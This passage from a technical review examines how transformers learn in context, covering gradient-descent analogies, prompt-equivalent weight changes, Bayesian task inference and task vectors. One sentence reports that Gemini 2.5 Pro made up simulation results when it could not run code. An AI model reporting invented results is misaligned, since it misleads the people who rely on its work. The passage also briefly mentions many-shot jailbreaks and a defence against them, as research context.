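Here the columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt and $\gamma$ is a small number. Ordinary gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a learning rate small enough for the high-variation directions is too small for the rest. The transformation shrinks the directions with the most variation, so a single learning rate works better for all of them. It resembles a rough approximation to multiplying by the inverse of $XX^\top$, the correction a second-order method would make by using the curvature of the error as well as its slope. With five separate layers, the outputs still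 matched GD++ closely, but mixing the trained weights with the constructed ones now raised the loss.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes a related refinement, in which the gradient is multiplied by a matrix before each step. This also lets different directions move at different rates. Which algorithm best matches a transformer's behavior may also depend on the model's size. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) reports that Akyürek and colleagues found gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved like ordinary least squares, which computes the best-fitting line directly.

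Standard transformers use softmax attention, which matches gradient descent less closely than linear attention does. In von Oswald and colleagues' tests, a single softmax head couldn't match one gradient step, but two heads came much closer. Judging by their weights, the two heads do this by subtracting one head's output from the other's. For small scores, $e^s$ is roughly $1+s$, so the subtraction cancels the constant and leaves something close to linear attention.

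When inputs and outputs came as separate tokens, rather than each token holding a whole demonstration, a two-layer network learned to match one gradient step, not two. The first layer apparently copied each output next to its input instead, much as the previous-token head does in an induction circuit.

Nonlinear tasks also need a feedforward block that first turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$. The attention layer can then take its step on those features, and the similarity between two inputs becomes $m(x)\cdot m(x')$, which makes this gradient descent with a kernel. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a kernel version for classification with softmax attention, a setting closer to the foo/bar prompt than regression is. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the analogy to prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores.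 They prove that attention can weight the attempts by their scores, as the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE does, though the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

### Learning in context without an inner optimiser

A model can also solve new regression tasks from a prompt without anything that looks like a built-in training procedure. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) used kernel regression, joining all the demonstrations and the query into one long input vector. The kernel compared whole prompts with the whole prompts in the training set, whereas in the retrieval account it compares one demonstration with the query. Because the kernel was fixed in advance, the model couldn't do feature learning, which means adapting its internal representations during training. It also had no attention heads and no layers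 that could take successive steps.

The model learned in three phases as the number of training prompts grew. At first it answered every prompt as if the task were the average of the training tasks. Then its predictions came close to those of ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line to noisy data, and it could handle tasks it had never seen. With still more data it began to memorise the training tasks and did worse on new ones. One example used only 16 training tasks, with seven demonstrations in each prompt.

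Turnbull and Simon attribute the order to the complexity of the functions. A kernel of this kind learns simple polynomials of its input first, and a polynomial of degree three is enough to approximate the general solution. The one-step formula derived above also has degree three, because each of its terms multiplies an output, an input and the query. A model could therefore produce answers close to those of gradient descent just because they are among the simplest useful functions of the prompt. This weakens arguments that infer an inner optimiser from a match in outputs, but it doesn't undermine von Oswald and colleagues' single-layer result, which rests on the weights.

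The theory also correctly predicted that memorisation in transformers depends on fine statistical details of the set of training tasks. Removing those details substantially delayed memorisation, even with the number of tasks held constant.

### The dispute over pretrained models

The networks discussed so far were all trained on regression prompts, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. Shen and colleagues stress that showing that a transformer can compute something does not show that a pretrained one does. Dai and colleagues had made the stronger claim about pretrained models in 2023, reporting that demonstrations change the activations of GPT-style models in much the same way as fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further on those demonstrations.

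Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on six text classification datasets with the same kind of model, at 1.3 billion weights. One of the original measures is the cosine of the angle between two changes in each attention layer's output, one caused by the demonstrations and the other by fine-tuning. A score of 1 means the changes have the same direction, and 0 means they have no relation. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs to equal length before subtracting them to compute each change. Deutch and colleagues showed that with this rescaling, two unrelated random changes can score 0.25. Without it, the average score fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

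They then ran the test on models with random weights, which can't learn in context. On four of the five datasets in this comparison, the untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one, so those scores are not evidence of a learned training procedure. The second measure, based on changes in attention scores, was less damaging to the hypothesis because the trained model scored clearly higher on three of the five datasets.

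Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural mismatch. In a forward pass, a layer can depend only on the layers below it, whereas in gradient descent the change to a layer also depends on the layers above it, because the error signal travels backwards from the output. They tried a version of gradient descent that respects the forward order, in which each layer predicts the next token and learns from its own error. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second. These scores are still low, so even this version leaves most of the change unexplained.

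Shen and colleagues compared outputs instead of activations. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight demonstrations from each of four datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then measured accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared, and how closely the probabilities of those shared tokens agreed. The prompted and fine-tuned models differed on all three measures. Reordering the demonstrations in the prompt changed the outputs much less than switching to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached only 42% accuracy on a news classification task, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. The team found a similar gap between prompting and fine-tuning when it updated only single attention matrices in the middle or upper layers, where an inner model might sit.

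They give two further arguments, which I would rank below these measurements in force if they stood alone:

- Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages their errors, so their order makes no difference, but a prompted model's answers change when someone shuffles the demonstrations. They changed more than those of fine-tuned models even when the fine-tuning took the examples one at a time. This rules out an exact equivalence. It doesn't rule out an approximate one, any more than order effects rule out retrieval.
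- The construction for linear attention needs more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are nowhere near that sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and many matrices without zeros have the same product.

### Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, took a different route, which needs no assumption about the task or the type of attention. They considered an attention layer followed by a feedforward block whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output at the query when the query stands alone, and $a_C$ its output when the context $C$ comes first. The feedforward block then receives $Wa_C$ instead of $Wa$. To get the same result without the context, change $W$ by

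$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Because $a^\top a=\lVert a\rVert^2$, multiplying this change by $a$ gives $W(a_C-a)$, and so

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a_C-a) = Wa_C$$

The rest of the block gets the same input as before, so it gives the same output. The change to $W$ is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one. It is also the smallest change that produces $Wa_C$ from $a$.

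The formula assumes little, but the weight change it gives can be specific to one query. For example, let $W = (2, 1)$ and $a = (1, 1)$, and suppose the context moves $a$ to $a_C = (3, 0)$. Then $Wa = 3$ and $Wa_C = 6$. The formula gives $\Delta W = (1.5, 1.5)$, and the new weights $(3.5, 2.5)$ turn $a$ into 6. Now take a second query with $a = (1, -1)$, which the same context moves to $(2, 1)$. The correct result is 5, but the new weights give $3.5 - 2.5 = 1$, the same as the old weights, so this query needs a different weight change.

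The equation is an identity, so it holds for any prompt, including one with no demonstrations, and for a network with random weights. It would also hold if the attention layer had inferred nothing from the context or had inferred the wrong thing. Dherin and colleagues state that the model never computes the weight change $\Delta W$. Finding $\Delta W$ requires running the model with the context first, because the formula contains $a_C$.

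They also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that this follows from the algebra, since for any sequence of weight changes $G_i$ one can define a loss whose gradient gives exactly those changes. This loss is meaningful in its own right only in special cases, such as linear attention with suitable weights, where it becomes the squared error of the regression task. Their experiments provide better evidence for learning. In a transformer trained on regression prompts, the implicit changes reduced the error at about the same rate as real fine-tuning and pointed in similar directions.

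In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (December 2025) brought the identity closer to real models. They extended it to every token position, to blocks after the first, and to the usual arrangement of residual connections and normalisation. Each position needs its own change to the weights. They checked the result on a five-layer transformer that learned regression in context.

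Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, derived the weight changes that can replace a prompt in the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other current models. In tests on Gemma 3, they removed the prompt and changed the weights to compensate. The model produced the same tokens, but only because they recalculated the changes for every new token. They caution that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

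A single weight change that worked for every query would be more useful and more like training. Dherin and colleagues fitted one to up to 100 queries in a one-layer regression model, and it then worked approximately on new queries. This has been harder to do in language models. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) applied a fixed rank-one change based on Dherin and colleagues' formula to a model with half a billion weights. On six tasks such as antonyms and translation, the model averaged 13% with this change, against 89% with sixteen demonstrations in the prompt. Skianis and Likas warn that a better implementation might score higher, but one would expect a low score from a change that is exact for only one query.

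### What "the prompt trains the model" can mean

The phrase is almost literally true of a small linear attention network trained on regression, as long as "the model" means the implicit $W$ and not the network's own weights. In a pretrained language model, the rank-one identity makes a version of the phrase true of every prompt, so we can't use that version to tell whether the model has learned anything.

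The phrase could also mean that a prompt and fine-tuning produce the same behaviour. Skianis and Likas found that models fine-tuned on the sixteen demonstrations gave the same output as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of test items. Much of that agreement is expected, because each was right nearly 90% of the time, and two methods with that accuracy and unrelated errors would both be right on about 79% of items. When the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned models repeated its wrong answer only 13% to 18% of the time. They also depended much more on the wording of the prompt. On five unfamiliar wordings, they scored between 17% and 30%, while the original model scored 80% with demonstrations in the same wording.

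Fine-tuning can also have broad effects because the same altered weights process every later question. The implicit change from a prompt differs from one query to the next and disappears when the context is removed, so the identity gives no reason to expect a prompt's effects to be as broad or to last. The training analogy has inspired a defence against many-shot jailbreaking, but the algebra can't show whether that defence works.

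## Task inference as Bayesian updating

The Bayesian account explains why learning to predict pretraining text could teach a model to infer tasks. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) sets out the standard version. Most documents keep the same subject and form throughout. A short biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that recognises the form early can predict the rest better, so pretraining favours models that infer this hidden property of a document, which Xie and colleagues call its concept.

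A prompt can set off the same inference. In one of their examples, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then stops after "Marie Curie was". The demonstrations fit a concept in which nationalities follow names, so the model should answer "Polish". The candidates in the task inference formula are now concepts, so the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p(y\mid \text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concept}} p(y\mid \text{concept},\text{query})\;p(\text{concept}\mid \text{prompt})$$

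The term $p(y\mid \text{concept},\text{query})$ is the probability of the answer if that concept is the right one. A concept in which occupations follow names, for instance, would favour "a physicist" over "Polish". The term $p(\text{concept}\mid \text{prompt})$ is the posterior, the probability of the concept after the model has read the prompt. If the demonstrations $D_i$ are independent once the concept is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

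$$p(\text{concept}\mid \text{prompt})\;\propto\; p(\text{concept})\prod_i p(D_i\mid \text{concept})$$

Here $p(\text{concept})$ is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in pretraining, and $p(D_i\mid \text{concept})$ is the likelihood, the probability that the concept would produce demonstration $D_i$. The sign $\propto$ means the results must still be scaled to add up to one.

### How evidence accumulates

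Suppose a prompt uses three labels, and the model considers two explanations. One is a task that fixes the label of every sentence, and the other is that someone chose the labels at random. The task gives each observed label a probability of 1 and random choice gives it 1/3, so each demonstration is three times likelier under the task. If the task has a prior of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and triple with every demonstration:

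| Demonstrations | Odds for the task | Posterior of the task | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 34% |
| 2 | 9 : 99 | 8% | 39% |
| 4 | 81 : 99 | 45% | 63% |
| 5 | 243 : 99 | 71% | 81% |
| 8 | 6,561 : 99 | 99% | 99% |

The posterior probability of the task passes 50% at the fifth demonstration. Its log-odds start at −4.6 and rise by 1.1 with each demonstration, so the evidence grows steadily even though the posterior barely moves at first and then climbs quickly.

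These odds don't depend on the query. If the query is a complaint about a hotel lift, a demonstration about a film triples the odds just as much as one about another lift. With a different query, the posterior after five demonstrations would still be 71%, whereas a kernel average would recalculate every weight. The query can add evidence if its wording is more likely under one explanation, but its resemblance to a particular demonstration doesn't matter.

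A demonstration's value depends on how well it separates the candidate tasks. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris. Both pairs fit "capital" and "largest city" equally well, so they don't help the model choose between Washington and New York for the USA. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out "capital". When asked to name the sport associated with a country, Qwen3-235B scored 60% with eight demonstrations chosen to identify the rule and 20% with eight ambiguous ones. This fits the Bayesian account, though the two sets also named different sports, which could have affected the scores in other ways.

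An instruction is also evidence, but a single instruction counts only once. If a misleading instruction favours random labels by nine to one, two extra demonstrations offset it. Tong and colleagues tested something similar by replacing the plus sign in addition problems, in prompts of up to 50 demonstrations. When every demonstration used the same wrong symbol, the probabilities of the correct digits settled as demonstrations accumulated. When the symbol varied from line to line, the probabilities still fluctuated at high counts.

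### Prompts that don't look like pretraining text

A list of demonstrations is an odd document. In a biography, an occupation is likely to follow "German", and "Mahatma Gandhi" is not. Each join between demonstrations is therefore an unlikely step, and it could count as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept $c^*$ still wins as demonstrations accumulate if, for every rival $c$,

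$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(c^*\,\Vert\, c)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Each demonstration has $k$ tokens, and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average log-odds that token $j$ adds in favour of $c^*$. The right-hand side limits the misleading evidence from the start of each demonstration and the delimiter between demonstrations. In the worked example, each demonstration adds 1.1 nats. If the starts and delimiters took away 0.6 nats per demonstration, the task would pass even odds at the tenth demonstration instead of the fifth.

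The proof also implies that longer demonstrations should help, because every token can carry evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 with a passage-completion test. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short demonstrations and 70.7% with five long ones. Repeating the five short ones gave 69.6%, while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The differences are small but in the expected direction. The failure of repetition to help doesn't favour either account, because a kernel average also stays the same when every weight is doubled.

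### The GINC experiment

Xie and colleagues also built GINC, a synthetic dataset in which they controlled the concepts. They generated 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens in total, from five hidden Markov models, one for each concept. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between hidden states and outputs a token at each step. In GINC, each hidden state combined an entity, such as Einstein, with a property, such as nationality, and a fixed table turned the pair into a token. The entity usually stayed the same from one step to the next while the property changed. The concepts differed only in how likely each property was to follow another. The vocabulary had 50, 100 or 150 meaningless strings of letters.

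They trained transformers on these documents, along with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step. The prompts contained up to 64 demonstrations, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. With the smallest vocabulary and the longest prompts, a 4-layer transformer scored 60%, a 16-layer one 85% and an LSTM 96%. These LSTMs have no attention heads, so in-context learning on this data can't require induction heads.

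Demonstrations stopped helping when all the training documents came from a single concept. They also stopped helping when the transitions in the training data were random, even though the network saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. This supports the idea that networks learn to infer concepts because each training document consistently follows one of several concepts. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts that were absent from training.

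Transformers trained on GINC showed two known quirks of GPT-3. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a version of GINC with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, though it could recover with more. Xie and colleagues suggest that this drop occurs because the prompt's unfamiliar layout initially interferes with the model's predictions. Han and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't explain the order effect. A network with 60% accuracy may be sensitive to order simply because it has learned the task badly.

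The data are also very different from real text. Five equally common concepts generated all the documents, each document followed exactly one concept, and each hidden state always produced the same token. A web page can mix several topics and voices, and nobody has a list of the concepts in a pretraining corpus or their priors. GINC therefore shows that a mixture of concepts can be enough to produce in-context learning, but not that this is why language models can do it.

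### Why Bayesian inference and retrieval can agree

Han and colleagues proved their theorem linking Bayesian inference to kernel regression for the same kind of mixture. For each input $x$, they define a matrix $T_x$ that records how reading $x$ changes the probabilities of the hidden states. The kernel compares these matrices:

$$K(x,x')=\mathrm{vec}(T_x)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(T_{x'})$$

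Here vec turns a matrix into one long column, and $\Sigma$ contains the covariances of its entries in pretraining text. Two inputs are similar if they have similar effects on the hidden state, whether or not they share any words. With $n$ demonstrations, part of the gap between the Bayesian prediction and this kernel average shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. The rest depends on how unusual the task is and doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

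A simpler case shows why the two predictions converge. Suppose the demonstrations differ only in their labels, and $k$ of the $n$ labels are "foo". A kernel average predicts "foo" with probability $k/n$, its observed share. A Bayesian who starts with every underlying rate equally likely predicts it with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. After two "foo" labels out of two, the predictions are 1 and 0.75. After 70 out of 100, both are about 0.70. The prior matters less as the data accumulate, so an experiment with many demonstrations may not distinguish the accounts by their predictions.

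Han and colleagues also explain why a transformer might use the kernel. Computing the Bayesian answer directly takes $2n$ matrix multiplications in sequence, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Once the earlier layers have encoded the inputs, a single attention layer can compute the kernel average. A retrieval circuit could therefore come close to Bayesian inference, as it did in Gibson and colleagues' small networks.

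Identical predictions can also come from different beliefs about the task. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) describe two priors for a regression problem that give posteriors with different shapes but the same average, and so the same average prediction for any query. To examine the beliefs, they had small transformers continue a sequence many times and treated the share of ones in each long continuation as a draw from the network's implicit posterior. For a network trained on coin flips in which every bias was equally likely, the draws after 5 ones in 32 flips closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior. A transformer can thus learn nearly exact updating if trained on such problems, but language models train on ordinary text.

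### The martingale test

One way to test language models without knowing their priors is to check the martingale condition. If $p_n$ is a model's prediction after $n$ observations, the average of its later predictions, taken over the data it expects to see, should equal its present one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{n+k}\mid \text{the first } n \text{ observations}\,]=p_n$$

In other words, someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, should already be more confident today. The Bayesian in the label example meets this condition. After two "foo" labels, it gives "foo" a probability of 0.75 for the next label. Another "foo" would raise that probability to 0.8 and a "bar" would lower it to 0.6, so the average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75.

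Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain the martingale condition with a drug trial of 100 patients. After 50 results, a company has a language model generate the other 50. The generated patients contain no new information, so generating some of them first shouldn't change the average prediction for the next one. This argument requires the order of the patients to be irrelevant, a property that statisticians call exchangeability. Any Bayesian model of independent draws from a fixed but unknown source is exchangeable, and every exchangeable model meets the martingale condition. A violation therefore rules out exact Bayesian inference of this kind. Meeting the condition is weaker evidence, because a retrieval rule that predicts the plain share $k/n$ of past successes also meets it.

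Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4, and concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected under Bayesian inference when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations became more frequent when they generated 100. Most models failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with added data than Bayesian inference requires.

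The failures on long runs are the weakest evidence against Bayesian updating because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, even rare slips add up when a model's output becomes its input. If a model departs from Bayesian updating on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. This doesn't explain the failures on shorter runs, but those come from small artificial tasks and from models that are now old.

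*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly followed Bayesian updating when the prompt included coin flips, and that most of their errors came from poor priors. The flips also influenced the models more than explicit statements about the coin's bias. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues, 2025) accepts the martingale violations but argues for the weaker claim that models are Bayesian on average over different orderings of the prompt. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, adds that the test results depend on prompting, and that asking a model to treat the data as exchangeable sometimes reduces the violations.

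In *From Drift to Coherence* (June 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly and read each option's probability directly from the model. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale condition, and then stabilised. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt removed most of the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

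Kim and colleagues treat the stable probabilities as the model's true belief, but their accuracy figures cast doubt on this. On a test of common-sense questions, the answers from repeated sampling without the five samples were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once. As they acknowledge, stability also does not show that a model is Bayesian. A model that merely copied its earlier answers in proportion to their frequency would have stable averages too.

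### Explicit updating with and without reasoning

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) compared models' stated beliefs with exact calculations in two tasks. In the first, a model had to use experimental results to identify which of eight fictional classes a protein belonged to. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed to calculate the posterior. The second was a game of twenty questions about animals, which tested whether the model's stated beliefs were consistent with its own judgements of how well each answer fitted each animal.

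All five models tested departed from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence when they answered without first writing out intermediate steps. By the end, they gave the correct answer at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian did. Writing out the steps closed most of the gap. On the simpler protein problems, the models that could reason this way came close to the exact posterior, and one matched the ideal Bayesian throughout. On harder problems without an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code. When it could, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal Bayesian.

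The results with reasoning show that models can apply Bayes' rule as arithmetic. They are weak evidence about what happens when a model answers immediately after reading demonstrations, because the updating then has to happen in the forward pass. The results without reasoning are more relevant but also limited, because a model might weigh hypotheses in its activations and still be bad at stating their probabilities as numbers.

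Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. Someone who gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes that can't both happen would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns at most 1. For nearly every model and rule of probability tested, more than half of the answers from separate conversations allowed a guaranteed loss like this. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. A model's beliefs, in this sense, seem to be specific to a context and can be inconsistent across contexts.

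### Tasks with a prior of zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a task with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero however many demonstrations support it. Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that the right concept was in the pretraining data, and their networks failed on concepts that were not. Yet language models can learn unfamiliar tasks, such as labelling praise as "foo".

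More demonstrations can overcome a very small prior. In the worked example, a prior of one in a million would raise the number needed to pass even odds only from five to thirteen. The objection therefore applies only if the model has no hypothesis corresponding to the task. The idea that a model can combine familiar parts, including general operations such as copying or reordering, also appears in Xie and colleagues' paper.

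Tong and colleagues developed an answer of this kind in October 2026. A model can carry out an entirely new task in steps, provided each step is a task it already knows. The demonstrations then only have to identify the steps. For a plan with $K$ steps and $N$ demonstrations, the total error is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k\right)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ measures how quickly the demonstrations identify step $k$, $\beta_k$ measures how hard that step is initially, and $\varepsilon_k$ measures how far the real model falls short of the Bayesian ideal. More demonstrations shrink only the exponential term. The errors add up across steps, so one unfamiliar step can make the whole plan fail.

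They illustrated this with Llama-3.2-3B, which they trained on six-digit addition and tested on seven-digit addition. One plan used only operations the model had been trained on, such as adding six-digit numbers, adding single digits and multiplying by ten. Its step-by-step probabilities were fairly steady. Another plan required seven-digit additions as intermediate steps and did worse than having the model answer directly.

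This solves the problem for an agent that already has a plan and writes down its intermediate results. It doesn't explain how a model finds the plan, or how it answers the foo/bar prompt in a single forward pass. In that case the combination has to happen inside the network, as in the circuit Gao and Gao traced, where some heads identify the class and others copy the matching label. A Bayesian can describe the result by including every pairing of classes and labels among the hypotheses, but much of the explanation then depends on the prior over those pairings.

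### Exact inference and weighing hypotheses

The evidence counts heavily against the claim that language models perform exact Bayesian inference in a forward pass. It counts much less against the weaker claim that they are usefully described as weighing hypotheses. For that description to be useful, evidence from different demonstrations should add up, demonstrations that better separate the candidate tasks should count for more, and tasks with higher prior probability should need fewer demonstrations. All of this can hold even if a model shows order effects, has poor priors, or gives evidence less than its full weight. If each demonstration in the worked example counted for half its full weight, the task would pass even odds at the ninth demonstration instead of the fifth. Researchers have used Bayesian models of this kind to predict how many-shot jailbreaks grow stronger with length and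 how demonstrations combine with activation steering.

Some cases fall between the weak claim and the strong one. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) sets four increasingly strict requirements for a Bayesian decision maker: its choices match those of Bayesian inference, its activations encode the right beliefs, the beliefs affect its choices, and it turns those beliefs into choices as the theory prescribes. The study tested versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that had to infer a traveller's preferences from earlier flight choices.

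A version of the model fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian reasoner matched that reasoner's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a version fine-tuned on the traveller's true choices. Both versions encoded beliefs about the traveller in their middle layers, the Bayesian-trained one more accurately. Editing these beliefs directly only partly changed the Bayesian-trained version's recommendations, and no single layer accounted for the effect. The original model matched the ideal reasoner about as often as chance, so whatever task inference it had learned in pretraining was of little use for this task.

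## Task vectors and the training conditions that produce them

If a model infers the task before it answers, its activations at some layer should encode the task separately from the query. To test for such an activation, called a task vector, researchers run the model on a prompt with demonstrations, record an activation, and insert it into a run on a prompt without demonstrations. If the model then performs the task, the activation held enough information to specify it.

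### Extracting and testing the vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran this test on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. They used 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. With the demonstrations "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", the procedure works like this:

1. Add a dummy query, such as "Plum →", after the demonstrations, so that the vector can't contain anything about the real query.
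2. Record the activation at the final arrow after a chosen middle layer.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrite the activation at its arrow, in the same layer, with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and check whether the answer is "Yellow".

Transplanting the vector kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models had with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. The layers after the transplant can't have looked up the answer in the demonstrations, because they had none to attend to.

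In an ordinary prompt, the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations, so Hendel and colleagues also tested what the model does when the demonstrations and the task vector conflict. They gave LLaMA-7B demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the demonstrations showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalising, the model capitalised 77% of the time. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

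Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular attention heads. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar a^t$. Then they shuffled the labels in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and put the average back for one head at a time. A head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

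$$P(y\mid \text{shuffled prompt, head output}=\bar a^t)-P(y\mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

The function vector is a task vector made by summing $\bar a^t$ over the highest-scoring heads. Ten heads were enough in GPT-J. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the network raised its accuracy without demonstrations on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

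The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means" with an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, so the vector seems to trigger later computation instead of supplying the answer. The information about which words are opposites stays in the weights. Both studies therefore show that a vector can select a task the model has already learned, which is weaker than showing that a vector can store a new one.

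A newer method avoids the search through heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their output on task prompts differs from their average output on a corpus. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no shuffled prompts.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Function-vector heads mostly attend to the labels in the demonstrations, as induction heads would. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. Function-vector heads typically had higher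 induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

Because of this correlation, removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations of each kind of head while keeping the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy little more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it severely, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is based on how well a model predicts later tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

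Some of the harm from removing function-vector heads is expected, because the researchers select these heads for raising the probability of right answers in few-shot prompts. The small effect of removing the remaining induction heads is more informative, because it suggests that the large drop Crosbie and Shutova measured came from heads that are both induction and function-vector heads. Their other test, which blocked only the induction pattern of attention, doesn't rule this out, since a head with both roles may need that pattern to read the labels.

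### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

To answer the foo/bar prompt correctly, the model has to answer with "foo" or "bar" and not some other word, and it has to pick the right one. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call these task recognition and task learning in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, a distinction that earlier work drew from models' answers to altered demonstrations. Task recognition here means recognizing only the set of labels. Yang and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for each in six Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 34 billion weights, using seven text classification datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt.

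Their scores use the way a model turns its final activations into probabilities. Each token $y$ has a vector $u_y$, and a head whose output $a$ points along $u_y$ makes that token more likely. Let $Pa$ be the part of the output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. With $y^*$ for the right label, the scores are

$$\text{recognition}=\lVert Pa\rVert,\qquad \text{learning}=\frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } a\cdot(u_{y^*}-u_{y'})}{\lVert Pa\rVert}$$

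Suppose the vectors for "foo" and "bar" are perpendicular and have length 1, and the right answer is "bar". A head that adds 3 along each vector has a recognition score of $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, and a learning score of 0, because it adds the same amount for both labels. A head that adds 0.5 along "foo" and 1.5 along "bar" has a recognition score of about 1.6 and a learning score of 1/1.6, or about 0.6.

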